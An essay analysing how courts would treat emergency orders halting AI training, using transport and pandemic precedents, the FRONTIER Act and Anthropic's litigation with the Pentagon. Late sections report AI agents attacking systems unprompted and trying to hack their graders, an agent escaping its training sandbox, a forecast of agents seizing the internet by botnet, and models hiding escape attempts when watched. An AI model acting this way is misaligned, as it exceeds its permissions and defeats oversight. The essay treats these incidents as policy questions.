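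*Mack Trucks* is much stricter. In January 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let makers of heavy diesel engines exceed a pollution limit if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. In practice the rule was for one company, Navistar, which was running out of the credits that let it sell engines above the limit. Its competitors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on meeting the standard, and they sued. The court found that the only emergency was Navistar's financial trouble, which it had brought on itself. Brown considered each ground for good cause separately:

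- Notice and comment may be impracticable when an agency faces an imminent threat to safety, the environment or national security. Navistar's losses were nothing like that.
- They are unnecessary only for a routine change that matters little to the industry and the public. The rule was temporary, but that was not enough.
- They are contrary to the public interest only if giving notice would itself do harm. EPA had argued that skipping notice would do no harm, which is a different point.

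An AI halt could hardly be routine, but it might qualify on either of the other grounds. Advance warning could make the danger worse, because developers might rush to finish their training runs or move them overseas.

### A concession that sank a safety rule

In September 2025 the FMCSA used an emergency rule to restrict commercial driver's licenses for many noncitizens who were in the country legally, including refugees and asylum seekers. Individual drivers and labor organizations challenged the rule, according to Transport Topics' *Why an Appeals Court Paused FMCSA's Non-Domiciled CDL Order*. On November 13 the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule while it considered the case.

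The agency had cited public safety, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that the agency had conceded there was "not sufficient evidence" of a measurable relationship between where a driver was domiciled and how safely he or she drove. The agency's own data suggested that the affected drivers held about 5 percent of commercial licenses but accounted for only about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes. According to the National Law Review, the court also found that the agency had probably failed to consult the states.

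Judge Karen Henderson dissented, accepting the agency's argument that advance notice could have caused a "concentrated surge" of applications, according to CCJ's *FMCSA's non-domiciled CDL rule in limbo after court grants emergency stay motion*. The majority's decision suggests that the risk of a rush is not enough without evidence that the people rushing to apply are dangerous.

In *Jifry*, Judge Rogers wrote that when the facts are uncertain, an agency making a policy judgment need only say so and explain what persuaded it. Yet the FMCSA's admission of uncertainty helped defeat its rule. The difference is probably that the FMCSA lacked evidence linking the drivers it restricted to the danger. An AI regulator could admit that it did not know how likely a catastrophe was, but it would need some evidence that models above the threshold were more dangerous than those below it.

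An agency can often fix a missing comment period before a court rules on it. In July 2025 EPA extended pollution deadlines for steel mills without taking comments first. It then considered comments and issued a final rule in December, after environmental groups had filed their opening brief. The following July, Judge Rao (2026) held in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the final rule had superseded the groups' procedural challenge. The court never decided whether EPA had good cause to skip comments, though the emergency version had been in effect for five months. An emergency order that halted AI development for that long could outlast a training run.

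An agency that takes public comment must still support its rule with evidence. The FMCSA issued a final version of its license rule in February 2026, and the D.C. Circuit put the challenge to the emergency version on hold, according to a brief by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026). When the court heard arguments about the final rule on September 15, judges asked whether the agency had reasonably justified its safety rationale, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*.

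### Masks and vaccines

Two broad emergency measures from the COVID-19 pandemic show why good cause is not enough if the agency lacks authority to act.

In January 2021 the CDC ordered passengers to wear masks on planes, trains and other public transport. The FRA based its Order 32 on this requirement. The CDC said its order was an emergency action and not a rule, but in case a court disagreed, it also claimed good cause to skip notice and comment.

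In April 2022 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, disagreed in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden*. She held that the CDC's mask order was a rule and that the agency had not adequately explained why it could not wait for comments. The CDC had relied on a 1944 law that allows "sanitation" and similar measures against disease. Mizelle read "sanitation" to mean cleaning things, which a mask does not do, and vacated the order nationwide.

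The decision is not a strong precedent. The public health emergency ended before the Eleventh Circuit decided the government's appeal, so the court vacated Mizelle's judgment as moot in 2023. The D.C. Circuit had also upheld TSA's own mask directives in 2021, under a transport security statute. But Mizelle's ruling showed that one trial judge could end a nationwide emergency order more than a year after it took effect.

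In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked an emergency standard that had much firmer statutory support. A 1970 law expressly lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue such standards without taking comments when workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or "new hazards". In November 2021, OSHA told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The standard covered about 84 million people.

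The Court held, by six votes to three, that OSHA probably lacked authority to issue the standard. The majority reasoned that Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate the dangers of work, not a disease that people could catch anywhere. It also objected that the standard treated lifeguards much like meatpackers, though their risks were very different. OSHA could probably have covered particularly crowded workplaces, where the job itself increased the danger.

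On the same day, the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccination requirement for staff at health facilities funded by Medicare and Medicaid. The Department of Health and Human Services had also skipped comments, and the Court accepted its claim of good cause even though the department had taken two months to write the rule. The requirement covered a narrower group and was closer to the department's usual work of protecting patients. It helps an emergency measure if the agency can connect everyone covered to a danger that Congress asked it to control, though covering a narrower group is not always enough.

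### Clear authority from Congress

*NFIB v. OSHA* was an early use of what the Court has since called the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Vague or little-used language in an old statute is usually not enough. A halt of all frontier AI training would almost certainly qualify, because the FRONTIER Act's top tier alone consists of companies that each spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

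Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a law let a regulator act against an "imminent hazard", a court would interpret that phrase without deferring to the regulator.

Courts still defer more to agencies on technical facts and predictions. In the steel mill case, Rao cited *Loper Bright* when deciding whether EPA had the power to extend its deadlines, but accepted the agency's judgment about how long the mills needed to comply. A court might likewise decide for itself whether a statute allowed an AI halt, yet accept an agency's reasonable prediction that a model could escape its controls.

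### Reasons that fit the whole class

An agency with clear authority must still give good reasons for its decisions. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. It then dropped the requirement because most manufacturers planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach, which might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone.

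Under *State Farm*, a court can reject a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend, or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence, but the court should not substitute its own policy for the agency's. In Hawaii, the FAA met this test because its evidence concerned the same kind of flight that it restricted. Pilots there had often lacked the time to find a safe landing place, so a higher minimum altitude made sense. People who crashed with flotation equipment were much less likely to drown.

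An AI regulator would have to explain why the danger began at around 10^26 operations. It could not prove that a model at 1.1 × 10^26 was dangerous while one at 9 × 10^25 was safe, but courts usually let agencies set somewhat rough numerical thresholds. The regulator could say that computation was the only measure it could apply quickly to every company. This would be more convincing than claiming that computation measured danger precisely, which a developer could refute by pointing to one smaller but more capable model.

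The regulator should also discuss obvious alternatives, such as stopping only runs that use a particular method, or letting training continue under outside supervision. It would not have to choose the mildest option unless the statute required that. But if it did not discuss an obvious alternative, the developers could make the same argument as in *State Farm*.

### What one successful developer wins

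In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot issue universal injunctions, which also protect people who did not sue. A judge can order the government to stop enforcing a policy against the plaintiffs, but the order should be no broader than necessary to give them complete relief. If this were the only remedy, a developer that won its case could resume training while its competitors stayed shut down, which would give them a strong reason to sue as well.

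But the Court expressly left open whether judges can still vacate a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to "set aside" unlawful agency action. A vacated rule no longer binds anyone. Some justices doubt that the act allows judges to vacate rules, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh has defended the practice. The D.C. Circuit has continued to vacate rules, including TSA's airport rule less than two months after *CASA*.

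The truck license case had a similarly wide effect. The day after the court suspended the emergency rule, an FMCSA official wrote in an email that the rule could not take effect and that states could issue licenses under the earlier regulations (Thomas, 2025, in *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Driver's Licenses (CDLs)*). The official did not limit that statement to the drivers who had sued.

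The limit on injunctions would probably matter little to an AI halt, because five to ten developers could all join the lawsuit. It would matter more to smaller companies that had not sued and later wanted to start a large training run.

A court that found a halt unlawful might still leave it in place for a time. In the airport case, Srinivasan vacated the screening rule but delayed the effect of the decision until TSA adopted a proper rule or decided that it did not need one. Screening continued in the meantime, and TSA had to report on its progress every 60 days. A court might do the same for an AI halt if the regulator had shown a real danger and made only a procedural error. It would be less likely to do so if the regulator had no power to order a halt, because taking comments would not fix that.

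### Halting all training without a new statute

Without a new law, the government would probably lose a case about an order halting all AI development above a set threshold. Its main problem would be a lack of legal authority, which even excellent evidence of danger might not overcome. It could not easily use the transport powers, which cover aircraft, trains, pipelines and the movement of hazardous materials. The Defense Production Act is mainly about getting goods made, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is mainly about transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A lawyer could perhaps read either act to cover some AI training, but *NFIB v. OSHA* suggests that a court would want much clearer statutory language.

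The President could issue the halt personally, which would avoid the Administrative Procedure Act because the act does not apply to the President. But the President would still need authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A court might allow more if a model were attacking the country, but that would be a reason to stop that model, not necessarily everyone's training.

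An unlawful halt could still delay training, because courts vary widely in how quickly they act.

| Measure | Time before a court first ruled against it |
|---|---|
| OSHA's vaccine-or-test standard | 1 day |
| FMCSA's emergency license rule | 6 weeks |
| EPA's penalties for diesel engines | 19 weeks |
| CDC's mask order | More than 14 months |
| TSA's airport screening rule | About 23 months, and the rule then stayed in force |

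An AI halt would probably be near the top of this table. The developers could afford to sue immediately and could show that idle chips were losing them money every day. Officials might still think an order that lasted only a few weeks was worthwhile if a model was dangerous enough. But a quick defeat in court could make developers less willing to cooperate, and it would leave the government without an order soon after it had publicly declared an emergency.

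### Halting all training under a statute like the pipeline law

The government's chances in court would be much better if Congress copied the 2016 pipeline power and adapted it to AI. The new law would need to expressly authorize the regulator to suspend training, including for a whole class defined by computation. It should also describe the hazard, such as a model that could escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. OSHA's statute also contained an emergency power, but the Court thought COVID-19 was the wrong kind of hazard.

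If Congress copied the pipeline law word for word, it would cause trouble, because an emergency order under that law cannot "alter, amend, or limit" the department's duties under the Administrative Procedure Act. An AI developer could argue that an order binding a whole industry is a rule, so the regulator must take comments or show good cause for skipping them. The better reading is that Congress would not have created a power to act immediately and then required months of comments. But later laws override the Administrative Procedure Act only if they do so expressly, so Congress should state that the comment requirement does not apply to an emergency halt, as it effectively did for the FAA.

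The requirement to act "only to the extent necessary" creates another difficulty. It would help persuade a court that the power had limits, but it would also give every developer an argument for being excluded from the order. In the earlier example of six developers, the suspected hazard was a training method that A, B, C and D shared. Stopping E, which used a different method, would be hard to justify as necessary.

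The regulator could instead order everyone above 10^26 operations to stop using that method. F, which would not disclose its method, could continue if it showed that it used another. This would still be an industry-wide order. Halting all six would make sense only if the danger came from something they shared, such as the lack of any reliable way to contain models of that size. The regulator would need to give that reason when it issued the order, because courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

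The administrative law judge would find the pipeline law's 25-day limit for a report even harder to meet if six developers submitted technical evidence at once. Combining the petitions would help, but the judge would still have to consider E's argument about its own method separately.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would send every case to the same district court, which would avoid the conflicting rulings possible under the pipeline law. That court would have to set a schedule within 10 days. Developers could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, and both courts would have to move as quickly as possible.

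A carefully reasoned halt under such a law would probably survive a court challenge in its first few months. The statute would establish the government's authority, and judges would be reluctant to overrule a plausible technical prediction when a mistake might kill people. The government's position would weaken with time, because it would have had time to gather evidence, take comments and try narrower measures. Congress should therefore set a deadline of perhaps 90 days for rulemaking, rather than the one-year wait in PHMSA's 2019 Federal Register rule, since a year is long enough for several AI training runs.

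## How courts treat an emergency order that names one company

An order that stopped one developer's training run would be easier to defend than a halt for the whole industry. Agencies routinely issue orders to individual companies, including PHMSA's corrective action orders and the FAA's suspensions of airline certificates, and courts have long experience reviewing them. The agency need not seek public comment, but under *Londoner* the company has a right to a hearing, which an emergency order postpones. The company will probably ask why the agency stopped it and not its competitors.

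### Acting before the hearing

In late 1948 federal officials seized 11 shipments of Nutrilite, a dietary supplement, because they believed a booklet sold with it misled buyers. They did not give the distributor a hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). It accepted that such seizures could do a business enormous harm, but held that a later hearing was enough when only property was at stake.

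*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is a better guide to an AI halt because it concerned orders to stop work. A 1977 law required the Secretary of the Interior to order a surface mine to stop work at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant environmental harm. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. The Court held that five days was fast enough and that the law described the danger specifically enough to limit mistakes. It added that some mistakes were inevitable and did not make the procedure unconstitutional.

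The hearing must still come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for him because state law did not guarantee a decision before the suspension ended. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let regulators take up to 90 days to decide a suspended bank president's case, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that requested a hearing immediately could have to wait 30 days for a decision. That would probably be constitutional if the danger were serious.

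Courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, to decide how much process a company should get. They weigh what the company could lose, how likely the agency is to make a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and the government's reasons for acting without it. Suppose a developer is training a model on 30,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. A halt would idle about $2.2 million of computing a day, or $97 million over the 45 days that a provisional order can last. The developer would lose less if it used the chips for other work, and perhaps far more if a competitor overtook it. But it could save a copy of the model and resume later, so a mistaken order would not destroy what it had built. If there were a credible risk of mass deaths, a court would probably let the government act first.

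The government might still have to give some notice. A two-hour call with the developer's engineers could reveal, for example, that an alarming test result came from a bug in the test. Two hours may be too long if the model is already copying itself to outside servers. But if officials had known about the danger for three weeks, they would struggle to explain why they had no time for the call.

### Starting with one competitor

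Companies often argue that an agency should not stop them while their competitors keep doing the same thing. The Supreme Court has rejected this argument twice. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Moog, a maker of car parts, to stop charging competing customers different prices. Moog wanted the order suspended until the FTC also stopped its competitors, because it expected to lose a lot of money in the meantime. The Court left the decision to the FTC, which knew the industry and had to choose how to use its limited staff and budget. Judges could intervene only if the company had first raised the issue with the agency and the agency had clearly abused its discretion.

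The company in *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967) made bathroom fixtures and gave discounts to customers who bought a full truckload. It offered evidence that larger competitors gave similar discounts, and asked the FTC to investigate the whole industry before enforcing an order against the company. The FTC refused. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, partly because the evidence did not show that the competitors' discounts were illegal. But Chief Justice Warren added that the FTC could not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

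These cases help an AI regulator less than they seem to. The FTC had found violations after hearing evidence, and it stopped only a pricing practice. A provisional AI order would come before a hearing and could keep a small developer from finishing its only product. Warren's warning might protect a startup that would run out of money during a 135-day halt, but it would do little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

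A halted developer could not easily make the regulator stop its competitors either. In 1979 a judge ordered the FAA to ground more DC-10s, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

The developer might also claim that the order violated its right to equal protection. This right usually protects groups, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) the Supreme Court confirmed that one person can bring a claim as a "class of one". When Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply, it demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. She claimed that officials resented an earlier lawsuit. The Court let her case go ahead because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same situation,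 for no rational reason.

Few AI developers could prove this. Olech's neighbors needed the same water pipe, whereas two frontier models may differ in size, training method and security. The developer would need detailed information that its competitors mostly keep secret, and the government could answer with almost any sensible reason for treating them differently. The Court has also been wary of these claims when officials have to make individual judgments. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), it gave the example of a police officer who stops only one of many speeding drivers, and who can't be successfully challenged just because the others were speeding too.

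### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A company has a much stronger claim if the government singled it out for its speech. Anthropic made this claim in 2026 after the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation excluded Anthropic from military contracts but did not stop it from training models. Even so, it is the closest example so far of an emergency order against an AI developer, because it took effect before the company could contest it.

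The contract dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic would not remove its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 that afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

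The formal designations came on March 3 under two statutes. Lawfare had found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because one of the statutes requires all challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the agency can restrict | Supplies for national security systems | An agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts |
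| Notice to the company beforehand | Not in the statute | Required unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

The courts split partly because section 3252 covers risks from "an adversary", while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress passed section 3252 out of concern about attacks on military systems, and Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit its definition of a risk. Anthropic argued that section 4713 also implied bad intentions. The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a technology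 trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warned that the government could now treat an openly negotiated contract term as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had been worried about deliberate subversion through deception. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

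The judges also saw the facts differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was "trust", which the government said it had lost partly because of the company's comments in the press.

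Lin therefore found unconstitutional retaliation. In such cases, a company has to show that its speech was a reason for what the government did, and the government can then try to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The government's behavior made that difficult to prove. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it told Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract.

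Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The ultimatum supports this view, since Hegseth demanded a change to the contract and did not ask the company to stop criticizing the government. But it does not explain why the government went further than ending the contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to the much wider penalties, especially Hegseth's demand that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

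This disagreement is harder to reconcile than the one over whether an adversary must be involved. That one depends on the wording of each statute, but here the same officials took both actions in the same dispute. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government nevertheless argued that Lin's ruling had no bearing on the D.C. Circuit case, because the two designations had different legal authorities, scopes and procedures.

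The courts also disagreed about due process. Lin ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic first and had not shown any urgent reason to skip that step. Officials had spent months negotiating and gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, which suggests the threat was not urgent. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic received the letter on March 4 and told the court on June 4 that it had the result of that later review, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A review that takes about three months lasts almost as long as a training run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips.

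Anthropic remains excluded under section 4713. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required and now had "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still pending in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because that court had reversed rulings in the executive branch's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

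Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) noted on July 30 that a defense appropriations bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a risk because the company declined contract terms.

### An order halting one developer's training run

Neither designation statute would let the government stop a training run, because both concern what agencies and their contractors buy. The government would need a law such as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed one, an order against a single developer would have a good chance of being upheld in court, provided the evidence concerned that developer's own model.

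Suppose the Secretary of Commerce halts only developer A from the earlier example, whose model copied itself to outside servers. The Secretary could use logs from those servers to prove the escape, but would also need evidence that further training adds to the danger, perhaps because each new version of the model evades A's controls more often. If an older model had escaped and the current training run were producing a different one, stopping the run might do nothing about the copies already loose. An order to shut down the old model and secure A's servers would then make more sense.

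Developer A might complain that developer B is using the same training method and can continue. *Moog* allows the Secretary to start with A, and A's escape is a rational reason to treat the two companies differently. But if the Secretary called the method too dangerous to use for another day and then ignored B for a month, a judge might still doubt either the danger or the Secretary's motives. The government had a similar problem in California when it conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. An order that relied on A's escape, and not just on a method that both companies used, would avoid most of this problem.

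A's strongest claim would be retaliation if officials had attacked its political views. Most leading developers comment on AI policy, so many could point to a comment that might have annoyed the government, but that alone would prove little. Hegseth's posts were much better evidence because they mocked Anthropic's beliefs while announcing the penalty. The memo explaining the security risk came three days later, which made it look like an attempt to justify a decision he had already made. A regulator should write down its findings before announcing an order, and officials should leave the company's opinions out of the announcement.

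Without signs of hostility, A would do better to argue that a complete halt went too far. This is probably the most common weakness in such orders, because hurried officials are likely to stop everything and work out the details later. Section 3252 required the Pentagon to find that no milder measures were reasonably available, but Lin noted that the Pentagon's record contained nothing about which ones it had considered. Although section 8 does not require it, the Secretary should explain why disconnecting A's data center from the internet, or letting training continue with government inspectors present, would not be enough.

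Section 8 lets only constitutional claims reach a court before a final order. A's lawyers would therefore have good reason to first describe an excessive order as a violation of due process, or look for evidence of retaliation, even if their best argument was that the Secretary had not shown a halt was necessary.

A could not count on a judge to block the order quickly either. Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on March 9, 2026. The California court temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation 17 days later, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It described the likely harm as financial and limited to one company, and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. A judge might be less deferential about a halt to commercial training, since the government would be restricting a company's own work and not just choosing a supplier.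 But the financial harm would again fall on a single company, and the government could argue that lives were at stake.

### A law that names the company

Congress could instead pass a law ordering a particular developer to stop. It would not have to hold a hearing or compile evidence as an agency does, and nobody could argue that it had exceeded its authority under a statute. But Article I of the Constitution prohibits Congress from passing a bill of attainder, which is a law that singles someone out for punishment without a trial. The ban keeps legislators from acting as a court. It generally does not apply to an agency, which must act within a law that Congress passed and whose compliance with that law judges can usually review.

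In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security directed federal agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, and in December Congress passed a statute banning the federal government from using them. Kaspersky challenged both measures, but called only the statute a bill of attainder. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress was protecting government networks from Russian interference, not punishing the company. The challenge to the directive also failed, because winning it would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute remained in force.

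TikTok lost on similar grounds. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named the app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and effectively banned TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days. Before the law could apply to any other company, the President had to make findings about that company. The D.C. Circuit held in December 2024 that the law was not a bill of attainder, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the First Amendment. It accepted that TikTok's size and the Chinese government's potential control over its data justified treating it differently from other apps.

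A US developer would have a better case than either of these companies if Congress acted after an accident. After a leak shut down Consolidated Edison's nuclear plant in 2000, New York's legislature concluded that the company had been careless and passed a law barring it from charging customers for the replacement electricity. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder, which the Constitution forbids both states and Congress to pass.

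The wording of a law against an AI developer would therefore matter a great deal. If Congress declared the developer reckless and closed it permanently, the law would look like punishment. It would look more like the TikTok law, which let ByteDance avoid a ban by selling the app, if the developer could resume training once it had shown that it could contain its models. But Congress would have to act much faster than it did with TikTok, because a developer that got 270 days to comply could finish a 96-day training run twice before the deadline.

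## Should an AI halt name one developer or cover all above a threshold?

Courts would probably uphold a well-prepared order against one AI developer, and might uphold an order against all of them if Congress had clearly authorized it. The choice should therefore depend mainly on whether the danger comes from one developer or several. Transport regulators have made this choice many times, with mixed results.

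| Case | Where the hazard lay | Who had to obey | How the agency drew the line | Did the activity stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone, 2025 | Defective pipe | One pipeline operator | The pipeline that broke, then matching pipe | Yes, until a restart at lower pressure |
| StarFlite, 2026 | Alleged false records and weak management | One charter operator | Its certificate | Yes |
| Metro-North, 2013 | No automatic control at sharp drops in the speed limit | One railroad | Its main lines | No, but it needed extra crew and new signals |
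| SEPTA, 2025 | Old trains and poor repairs | One railroad | One type of train car | No, but it had to inspect and repair them |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Flight control software | Everyone flying it in the US, and US airlines abroad | Aircraft model | Yes |
| DC-10, 1979 | Mainly maintenance | Everyone flying it in the US | Aircraft model | Yes |
| MD-11, 2025 | Weak part in an engine mount | Owners of the type | Aircraft model, then similar pylons | Yes, until inspection and repair |
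| Galaxy Note 7, 2016 | Batteries | Passengers, shippers and airlines | Phone model | The phone could not fly, but flights continued |
| Unattended trains, 2013 | Poorly secured hazardous cargo | All railroads | Mainly the number of cars | No, but they had to take precautions |
| Flammable liquid trains, 2015 | Severe derailments in cities | Railroads running large trains | Number of tank cars | No, but they had to slow down |
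| Flight cuts, 2025 | Air traffic control staffing | Airlines | Flights at 40 airports | Partly, by 3 to 6 percent |
| September 11, 2001 | Possible further hijackings | All civilian aircraft | Every flight | Yes, for about two days |

### The pattern and its exceptions

Agencies usually matched the order to the apparent source of the hazard. They ordered one company to act when the fault seemed to be in that company, and grounded a whole aircraft type when the flaw seemed to be in its design. If the danger came from something the whole industry did, such as leaving oil trains unattended, they required companies to change the practice but let them keep operating.

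Regulators often had to decide how widely to apply an order before they knew the cause, however. The FAA grounded every DC-10 for five weeks because of cracks that came mainly from a maintenance shortcut. The FRA made the opposite mistake in 2013, when it treated missing speed controls as a problem only at Metro-North. Its order left Amtrak free to run trains without the same protection, and eight people died in Philadelphia.

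A hazard can also extend more widely than the number of companies under an order suggests. Keystone's defective pipe came from a manufacturer that may have sold similar pipe to others, but PHMSA dealt with it through one operator. The 787 order covered a whole design but affected only one US airline. If only one AI developer used a dangerous training method, an order against that developer would have the same effect as an order against the method until a second developer adopted the method.

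The clearest exception came on September 11, when the FAA stopped a whole industry. It could not tell which flights were dangerous, and it needed only a short halt. A regulator that could not tell which AI developers had a dangerous flaw might reasonably stop all of them for a few days, but that reasoning would not justify stopping them for six months.

Agencies also avoided long industry-wide stops because people needed the trains and planes. Halting AI training would be less disruptive, because customers could keep using existing models, so the transport record is weaker evidence against an industry-wide AI halt than it first appears. But the FAA usually had some idea of what would make an aircraft safe, whereas an AI regulator might not have any fix to approve.

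### Loss of control at one developer

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the software that graded their work. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the attack injured no one and did little economic damage. The nearest transport precedent is the order to Metro-North, a single railroad, so an emergency order would probably have named only OpenAI.

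Under the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report even if it does no harm. But the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* also notes. The July incident fell far short of the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage, so to use that power the Secretary would have had to predict something worse.

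In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast would support an order against OpenAI's next model better than one against the model involved in July. Because it is only a forecast, the Secretary would also need test results showing how close the next model was to that ability.

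An order against OpenAI would have let every other developer continue. Amodei warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His claim is fairly credible, since it counts against his own company. But mild incidents are weak grounds for halting everyone, and better grounds for making the other developers check how they contain their agents.

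OpenAI paused voluntarily in September, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated system where it was training. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. As with the MD-11s that UPS and FedEx grounded voluntarily, a binding order would still have mattered, because it would have prevented OpenAI from deciding by itself when to resume.

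Deciding when to lift such an order would be hard. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that reports of escapes could fall because the model has stopped trying to escape or because it has learned to try only when nobody is watching. A few weeks without reports would therefore prove little. The regulator would need to test the developer's containment directly, for example by having outside experts try to get a model out.

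### A flaw that several models share

Suppose a developer publishes a model's parameters, 200 companies run copies of it, and testers find a phrase that makes the model ignore its safeguards. The nearest precedent is an airworthiness directive. The regulator would have to find that the model was dangerous and that other copies probably had the same flaw. The second finding would be almost automatic for exact copies. For fine-tuned versions, the regulator could use the FAA's approach and presume that the flaw remained until the owner showed otherwise.

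This order should bind everyone who runs the model, whether or not they have trained one. They would be hard to find, whereas the FAA knew who owned almost every MD-11. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so a regulator might never find most copies of a popular model.

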